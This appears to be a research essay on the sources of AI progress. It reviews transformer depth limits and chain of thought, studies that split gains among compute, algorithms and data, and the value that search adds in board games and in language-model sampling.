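Suppose a text says that a ball is under one of five cups, then lists a long series of swaps (cups 2 and 5, then cups 1 and 2, and so on). A person can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this, because its number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another, however long the list is.

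The model can take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. If each round takes one layer, ten layers can handle about a thousand swaps and twenty can handle about a million. But a long enough sequence will need more layers than any fixed number, and training may not find this method.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a general version of the limit. In one pass, a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most experts believe that tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of shuffles is outside this class. If they are right, widening the model or training it for longer would not remove the limit.

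Writing out intermediate steps does remove this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. The written text works as a memory, and the model runs once more for every token it adds. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

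The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Still, today's reasoning models routinely write out long intermediate work, so the one-pass limit is a poor argument that they can't solve such problems. Getting around the limit this way takes extra inference compute each time, since a thousand swaps require at least a thousand extra tokens.

### Small recursive models

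Another way to get more steps is to run a small network repeatedly on its own internal state, without writing any text. In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted attention by scoring about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with only 27 million parameters and no language pretraining. Its designers, who said the brain inspired the arrangement, linked a slow module intended for planning to a fast one intended for details.

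ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles its developers hadn't seen, where it scored 32%, and then changed one part at a time to find out what mattered. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it came within about 5 points of the original. The outer loop mattered much more. In this loop, the model proposes an answer, feeds the result back in and refines it several times, both in training and when solving puzzles. Much of the performance also came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles it then had to solve. The contest allows this, but it means the model wasn't drawing mainly on general skills learned elsewhere.

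The Tiny Recursive Model replaces the hierarchy with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, which it still applies repeatedly. Its developer reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

These results are good evidence that repeated refinement can replace many parameters on a narrow kind of puzzle. They give little reason to think the brain-inspired hierarchy helps, since an ordinary transformer in the same loop did nearly as well. Neither model can read a question or write a program, so their scores don't show how such a loop would perform in a general system.

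### Architectures that make large training runs possible

Some architectural advances matter mainly because they let developers train deeper networks, and so use more compute. During training, a signal about each error travels back through every layer. If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers, while at 1.1 it grows almost 14,000-fold and training fails. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the signal a direct path. Normalisation keeps the numbers in each layer within a reasonable range.

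Small details of this kind can determine whether a large training run works. HybridNorm, one of the two changes that passed Zhao's corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters, moves some of the normalisation from before a block of calculations to after it. At 3 billion parameters, with 28 layers instead of 24, all three training runs that used it crashed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Different settings might have prevented the crashes, but someone who had tested only the smaller model would have expected HybridNorm to work.

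The transformer's main advantage over the LSTM came partly from making better use of hardware. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, which lets it track a series of cup swaps in a single pass but leaves most of a modern chip idle. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at the same time, because the whole text is already known. It does so in a fixed number of sequential steps, which makes it quick to train on thousands of chips but limits what it can compute in one pass.

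Mixtures of experts add parameters with little extra computation. In experiments by Narang and colleagues, the Switch Transformer, with 1.1 billion parameters, used only about 5% more operations than the 223-million-parameter baseline and lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.758.

Comparisons at equal FLOP can understate advances like these. They count an operation the same whether the design keeps every chip busy or often leaves some idle, and they omit designs whose training crashes before using the full compute budget. A laboratory that credits its latest model to a hundredfold increase in compute may have been able to use that compute only because of earlier changes to the architecture.

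## How much progress came from compute, algorithms and data?

Laboratories multiplied their compute during the same years that they adopted the transformer, improved its details and collected better text. Because these changes happened together, researchers have to estimate their separate effects, either by fitting formulas to the results of published models or by rebuilding old methods and training them alongside new ones. Their estimates of the gain in training efficiency over roughly the same decade range from under 100-fold to 22,000-fold.

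### Estimates from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they recorded the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more valuable as time passes:

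L = A / (N × e^(g × t))^α + B / (D × e^(h × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since some starting date, and g and h are the rates of improvement. If h is 0.7, a token becomes twice as effective each year, because e^0.7 is about 2. By this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The figure of 22,000 comes from extending this kind of progress from 2014 to 2023. Compute itself grew about a million-fold over the period, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

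The total is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold, while 22,000-fold requires about 7.5 months. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to totals from 17 million-fold down to 190-fold. Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

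They also divided the improvement in predictions using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be counted. Compute's share in the earlier example, which was 23% or 92% depending on the order, becomes 58%. By this method, greater efficiency accounts for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Larger models and more text account for the rest.

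Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all laboratories as having the same algorithms in any given year. In reality, some laboratories have better algorithms, and each laboratory considers the quality of its own when deciding how much data and compute to use. Suppose Anthropic's methods were so good that it could release the leading model with a modest amount of data, while xAI needed a huge amount to keep up. More data would then seem to help little, because the laboratories using the most data would have the worst methods. The fit would underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also used the most data, these errors would be reversed.

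In controlled experiments, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but the fit to published models gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is estimated by dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the estimate may be nine times too high. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold. But the two exponents could differ for other reasons, and Ho's team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A safer conclusion, from Whitfill's simulations, is that the estimate can err in either direction. A true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data, and at 93% when they tended to be used with less.

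A simpler approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The result can depend heavily on the level chosen. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, every year.

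### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing known innovations. They began with ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A better arrangement of normalisation cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters by 1.67, a better way of encoding the positions of tokens by 1.44 and SwiGLU by 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

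Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For improvements to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Replacing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate the value of each. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. Including other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers brings the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

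The gap might exist because the tests were so small. To find out, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the training for each design and fitted a power law to the reducible loss:

Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Early transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage grows. On the fitted lines, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Epoch AI quotes slightly different gains from an earlier version of the paper.

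### Extrapolating to 2023

A notable model of 2023 used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula for the early transformer gives a reducible loss of 0.81 nats at that budget. According to the LSTM's formula, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same loss, or about 1,400 times as much compute. At a transformer budget of 10^16 FLOP, the same calculation gives a factor of only 14.

Using unrounded numbers, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes together produced a gain of about 1,300 times at 2023 budgets. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text contributed a factor of 352, and switching to Chinchilla's rule contributed a factor of 3.7. Mixtures of experts and the other improvements multiply the gain by another 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the switch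 to Chinchilla's rule account for 88% of that total.

The largest training runs in the experiment used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the calculation extends the transformer's line across about five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's across about eight. If the lines are right at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485 if the true difference between the exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the present figure.

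The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The factor of 3.7 comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and the calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly before changing to Chinchilla's. It also uses the original Chinchilla formula, whose fit Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty. But the factor is plausible, since Ho and colleagues had calculated a saving of two to four times for the same change.

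Ho's team credited the transformer with a gain of only 7.2. Their formula assumed that the transformer lowered the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it would have counted any growth in the transformer's advantage with scale as general progress over time. That would explain how one invention in 2017 could look like steady progress from many inventions. This explanation is likely because the experiment directly measured a difference in slope, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

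### How the choice of reference changes the result

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time and no change in method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, or more than elevenfold in five years. But its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so progress by that measure is zero.

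Both measurements are correct. The laboratory would need ever more compute to match its latest model with an LSTM, but no one would have trained an LSTM anyway. Exponential improvement measured against an old method is therefore no evidence of recent invention.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the problem to the usual formula, capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Analysts calculate A by dividing capability by T, so A absorbs anything that compute alone doesn't explain. The paper contrasts this with a deliberately extreme formula:

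capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability to 400. An analyst who used the usual formula would calculate A as 10 before T doubled and 20 after, and would report that algorithms had become twice as good when only compute had changed.

Compute doesn't explain all the progress, because newer models also do better than older ones at the same compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, although both used the same training compute. That comparison implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, but it doesn't separate better algorithms from better data.

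### What explains benchmark scores since 2022?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, long after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

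The left side is the log-odds of the score. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The "period" term measures improvements that all developers shared, the "company" term measures one developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model.

Shared progress over the whole period was worth 7.5 times the compute. The compute of the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. If these were the only two factors, effective compute would have grown by 5,000 × 7.5, or 37,500 times, and the share due to compute on a logarithmic scale would be:

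log₁₀(5,000) / log₁₀(37,500) = 3.70 / 4.57 = 81%

Using their full equation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They also broke down the rise from Llama 2 70B's score of 30% to GPT-4.5's 85%. Compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the whole increase of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the company term 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. The negative remainder means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

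Many of the 809 models are versions of the same base models, so they represent far fewer independent training runs. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, but compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. The result for shared progress depends heavily on the sample. Applying their conversion to the coefficients they report for 122 models from major developers gives a gain of about 2.2 instead of 7.5. For the half of those models with the most compute, it gives about 51, and ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. We can therefore be much more confident that compute was the largest factor at the frontier than we can be about its exact share or that of any other factor.

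Differences between models can be larger than years of shared progress. Within one company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 186. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute figures and from training aimed at one kind of test. But a company's general know-how can't explain differences among its own models. Mertens and colleagues suggest specialisation, fine-tuning and experimentation instead.

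Efficiency mattered most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to this fall. But if a developer distilled a small model from a large one, this figure excludes the large model's compute.

### Better text

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what analysts call algorithmic progress is better data. According to Millidge, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers used more text and included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. In Millidge's view, this data prepared Qwen3 for the tests used to compare models. Llama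 2 might know more about obscure internet forums, but the tests don't cover that knowledge.

Laboratories also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of the training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each. This spending shows that laboratories value data, but not how much compute the data saves. Millidge therefore proposed training old and new model recipes on both old and new text, with the same compute.

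In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained models on combinations of published model recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the text accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

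If the gains from models and data were independent, changing both would cut compute by a factor of 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The experimenters describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the smaller joint gain suggests that the compute savings overlap considerably, as in Gundlach's ablations.

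The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because the tests measure knowledge of ordinary web prose. A test of legal reasoning might have reversed the order. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at larger scale, between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, in which one carefully filtered dataset was reportedly worth a factor of 10, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. A large gain from filtering is therefore plausible, but its size depends on which collections researchers compare.

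### Five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts improvements in language models into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that these have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018.
- Methods that make long passages practical. Byrnes thinks these are very important but can't put a number on them.
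- Optimisation for particular hardware. This can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including expert demonstrations and distillation.
- Changes that add abilities instead of saving compute, such as training models to reason at length or to handle images.

Gains from hardware optimisation are easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory's chips run at 60% of their rated speed. The laboratory buys more chips, and communication delays between them cut this to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as fast, but an analyst who estimates compute from the number of chips, assuming 60% throughout, has already included that gain. Listing it as an algorithmic improvement would count it again.

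Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but the split is only a guess. Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, measured none of them separately, and says he has no experience of training language models. The overall fall in cost is still useful evidence.

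One objection in the discussion of Byrnes's essay is that his last category does contain efficiency gains. If reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, analysts can express the difference as a reduction in compute. This reduction would appear in benchmark scores but not in a study of loss, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

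### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Method and sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to the loss of about 231 models, 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, 2014–2023 | Time, compute and methods changed together |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Old components restored in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, and comparison with an LSTM | 7.9-fold gain in efficiency | Tiny models and a limited list of innovations |
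| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Scaling lines for LSTMs and transformers, plus published estimates | 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute | Extrapolation over five to eight orders of magnitude |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models, 2022–2025 | 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute, 7.5-fold shared progress | Estimated compute for closed models, and many related models |
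| Exchange of recipes and text | Training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, with recipes and text from 2019–2025 | 12.0-fold from data, 3.7-fold from recipes | Small models and easy tests |
| Byrnes | Cost of matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 600-fold lower cost, perhaps 8-fold from data | The split is a guess |

The starting year explains much of the difference. The experiment that swapped recipes and text started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and used the best model size for every combination. Its figure of 3.7 for recipes therefore excludes both the change from LSTM to transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Removing the first from Gundlach's total reduces it from 3,360 to about 10, and removing the second as well reduces it to 2.6. The two studies therefore nearly agree on how much compute later refinements to the transformer saved, although their totals seem to differ by a factor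 of about a thousand.

Scale can change each source's share of progress as well as the total. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but filtering text may help larger models less, because they can spare more capacity for poor text and may run out of data if developers filter too strictly. Experiments at 10^19 FLOP also can't measure the value of recipe changes that keep much larger training runs from crashing. The two-thirds share for data may therefore be too high for the largest models.

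Loss and benchmarks also measure different improvements. A million worked algebra problems may greatly improve a model's mathematics score but barely improve its predictions of Wikipedia articles. Ho's estimate is based on loss, so it probably misses most of the effect of the targeted data that Millidge describes. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a related point in a reply to a discussion of Millidge's essay. Their estimates are also based on loss, and the gap between 3,360 and 22,000 does not measure what data contributed.

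Analysts also count data's contribution in several categories. Ho's formula counts better text as greater efficiency, while Mertens's regression divides it among shared progress, company methods and the remainder. Analysts count extra tokens as extra compute. In Ho's Shapley calculation, more text accounts for 36% of the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The claim that progress came mostly from compute therefore includes the benefit of training on much more text.

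Epoch AI reviewed this literature in 2026 and found that the uncertainty ranges of estimates for pretraining ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues, which combined many benchmarks instead of using loss, estimated about sixfold a year with its main method. The reviewer's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

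A tenfold gain each year would compound to nearly a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, which seems far too much for the visible changes in architecture to explain. Better data and scale-dependent gains could both help explain it, but the reviewer could not account for the full amount with either. The reviewer also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains appear only when compute grows, so better data is the more likely cause of that improvement.

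## What does search add to a trained model?

A trained model can often do better by using more compute on each question, and much of that compute goes into search. Board games are the best place to measure the effect of search, because researchers can have the same trained network play with and without it.

### Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, according to its designers' paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). In three minutes it looked about 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 5 × 10^17 sequences of that length, but Deep Blue could examine only about 2 × 10^10 positions in three minutes. Alpha-beta pruning made up much of the difference by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose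 the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If another move lets the opponent capture its queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without checking the opponent's other replies.

The 1996 version of Deep Blue searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov. Campbell and colleagues decided that its search was good enough, and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. They expanded it from about 6,400 hand-built features to over 8,000. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so we can't tell whether Deep Blue won the rematch because of better evaluation or faster search.

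AlphaZero replaced the hand-built formula with a neural network that learned from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, at a minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

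AlphaZero examined 1/875 as many positions as Stockfish but did not necessarily use less compute. Its neural network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's sum of hand-built terms, and it ran on four of Google's AI chips while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so learning had made search more valuable instead of replacing it. Stockfish's developers have since added a neural network to evaluate positions.

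### How the search works

AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until the line reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
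2. Have the network evaluate that position.
3. Add the evaluation to the running average of every move along the line, and add one to each move's visit count.
4. Return to the current position and start again.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The most promising move in step 1 is the one with the highest value of:

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

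Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is its visit count. U is therefore large for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are two moves, A with P = 0.6 and B with P = 0.3. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Q starts at 0, and the constant of proportionality is 1.

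| Round | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.3 | B | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 | B | |

The network initially rated move A highest. When the search examined A a second time, it found a strong reply for the opponent, so it switched to B, which turned out better.

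AlphaGo Zero also used this search to train its network. It ran 1,600 rounds of search for each move and adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Another network with the same architecture, trained on human games, was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

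### Playing strength without search

Players' Elo ratings predict the results of games between them, and a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144 with search. The trained AlphaGo Zero network alone was therefore nearly as strong as the older program with search, and adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

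*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison for chess in a tournament between programs. Leela Chess Zero is an open project that builds on AlphaZero. The "value" column shows a player that uses only the network's estimate of who is winning, and the "policy" column shows one that uses only the network's move probabilities.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 rounds of search |
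|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 440 to 480 Elo points to the better of the two searchless players, and a player that much stronger would score about 93% against it. A better network can make up most of that difference, since Leela's value network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. With 270 million parameters, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is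 grandmaster level. Few of the positions in a new game appear in the training data, so memorisation can't explain its rating.

The transformer learned from an enormous amount of search, although many readers took the result to show that good chess needs none. Stockfish had searched for 50 milliseconds on every move it labelled. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela team, describes the transformer as the distillation of a search-based algorithm. The distillation was also incomplete, since the transformer was rated 2,299 in the tournament and Stockfish 2,711.

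### The exchange rate between training and search

In principle, a developer can choose between training a network for longer and letting it search more when it plays. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, he varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player keep the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move.

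The better choice depends on how many moves the model will play. Suppose one player takes 10^16 FLOP to train and 1.5 × 10^9 FLOP per move. By Jones's rate, an equally strong player could take 10^17 FLOP to train and 10^8 FLOP per move. The first player uses less total compute up to about 64 million moves, and the second uses less after that.

Jones had thought compute during play was worth much less than compute for training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He later reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. This substitution has limits. A search can't be narrowed to less than one position, and each network's strength levelled off as its search grew.

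Each tenfold increase in training compute raised ratings by about 500 points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that the win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if compute mainly gave a player more strategies to choose from. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a similar relationship between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate comes only from Hex.

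### Many attempts and a way to check them

In a game, the rules determine who has won, but a language model that searches by writing many answers needs another way to determine which is right.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.01. The chance that 100 independent attempts include at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If nothing can distinguish the right answer from the others, the model has to pick one of the 100 at random, and its chance of success is still 1%. If a test accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones, about a third of the answers that pass will be right. A system that returns the first answer to pass will then succeed 32% of the time with 100 attempts, and more attempts can never raise that above 34%. With a perfect test, the system would succeed 99% of the time with 500 attempts.

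Majority voting needs no test, because the system returns the answer that appears most often. It works well if 40% of attempts are right and the errors are all different. If 1% are right and 5% give the same wrong answer, extra attempts make the system more likely to return that wrong answer.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts succeeds. On four sets of mathematics and programming problems, it drew 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models, and coverage rose smoothly with the number of answers. A fifth test, SWE-bench Lite, uses unit tests to check solutions to 300 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. DeepSeek's coding model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. These models are long out of date,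 but the way coverage rises with more attempts is still informative.

If every issue had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. They solved just over half, so the model's chance must have been close to zero on many issues. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the same attempts and found that the unsolved share falls roughly as a power law:

unsolved share ∝ k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts

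Each tenfold increase in attempts solves about a quarter of the remaining issues. After 250 attempts, 44% were unsolved, and reducing that to about 25% would take 25,000 attempts, if the trend holds that far. On HumanEval, an easier programming test, a small Llama model had an exponent of 0.34, so a tenfold increase solves more than half of the remaining problems.

When chances of success vary this much, it is inefficient to keep trying each issue until it is solved. By the same analysis, solving 15% of the issues would take 9,576 attempts that way, but only 293 if the system moved on to others. The unit tests used as the verifier were also unreliable. On 34 of the 300 issues, they did not always give the same result for the same answer.

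### Longer reasoning

When a model makes several attempts in parallel, it can't use the results of one to guide another, but within a long chain of reasoning it can drop an idea that has failed and try something else. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 43, a model might write that (9 + 5) × 2 is 28, which is too low, and then find that 9 × 5 − 2 is 43. This is a form of search, and the text records what the model has tried.

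In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared longer reasoning with voting among parallel answers, using a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Longer reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but voting could reach it up to 1.6 times as fast because the attempts ran at the same time.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared the benefits of inference compute and model size. It tested a search guided by a learned verifier that scores each reasoning step, and a process in which the model adapts its answer as it works. The better method depended on the question's difficulty. Choosing the method to suit the question was more than four times as efficient as generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the one the verifier scored highest. With total compute held equal, a small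 model with extra inference compute could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model sometimes solved without the extra compute. Unlike Jones's figure for Hex, this trade-off between inference compute and model size doesn't apply to the hardest problems, which first require a larger or better-trained model.

Reasoning models combine longer chains of reasoning with reinforcement learning, and a calculation from October 2025 attempted to separate their effects. It compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet, assumed to be its base model, using benchmark results collected by Epoch AI. The calculation estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do with answers as short as the base model's. Any improvement over the base model at that length was attributed to better training, and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

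| Benchmark | Points from better training | Points from longer reasoning | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier suggested that training and longer answers each contributed about half of the improvement. It compared the models with reasoning mode switched off, but even then Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, so Epoch counted some of the benefit of longer answers as a benefit of training.

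Both splits have the same problem as the earlier attempts to divide progress between compute and algorithms. On MATH, reinforcement learning had trained the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long well. The base model might have gained little from that much extra text, in which case most of the 28 points required both changes. The calculation covers only one pair of models from one company. It is more convincing about cost, because the developer pays for the training once but for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

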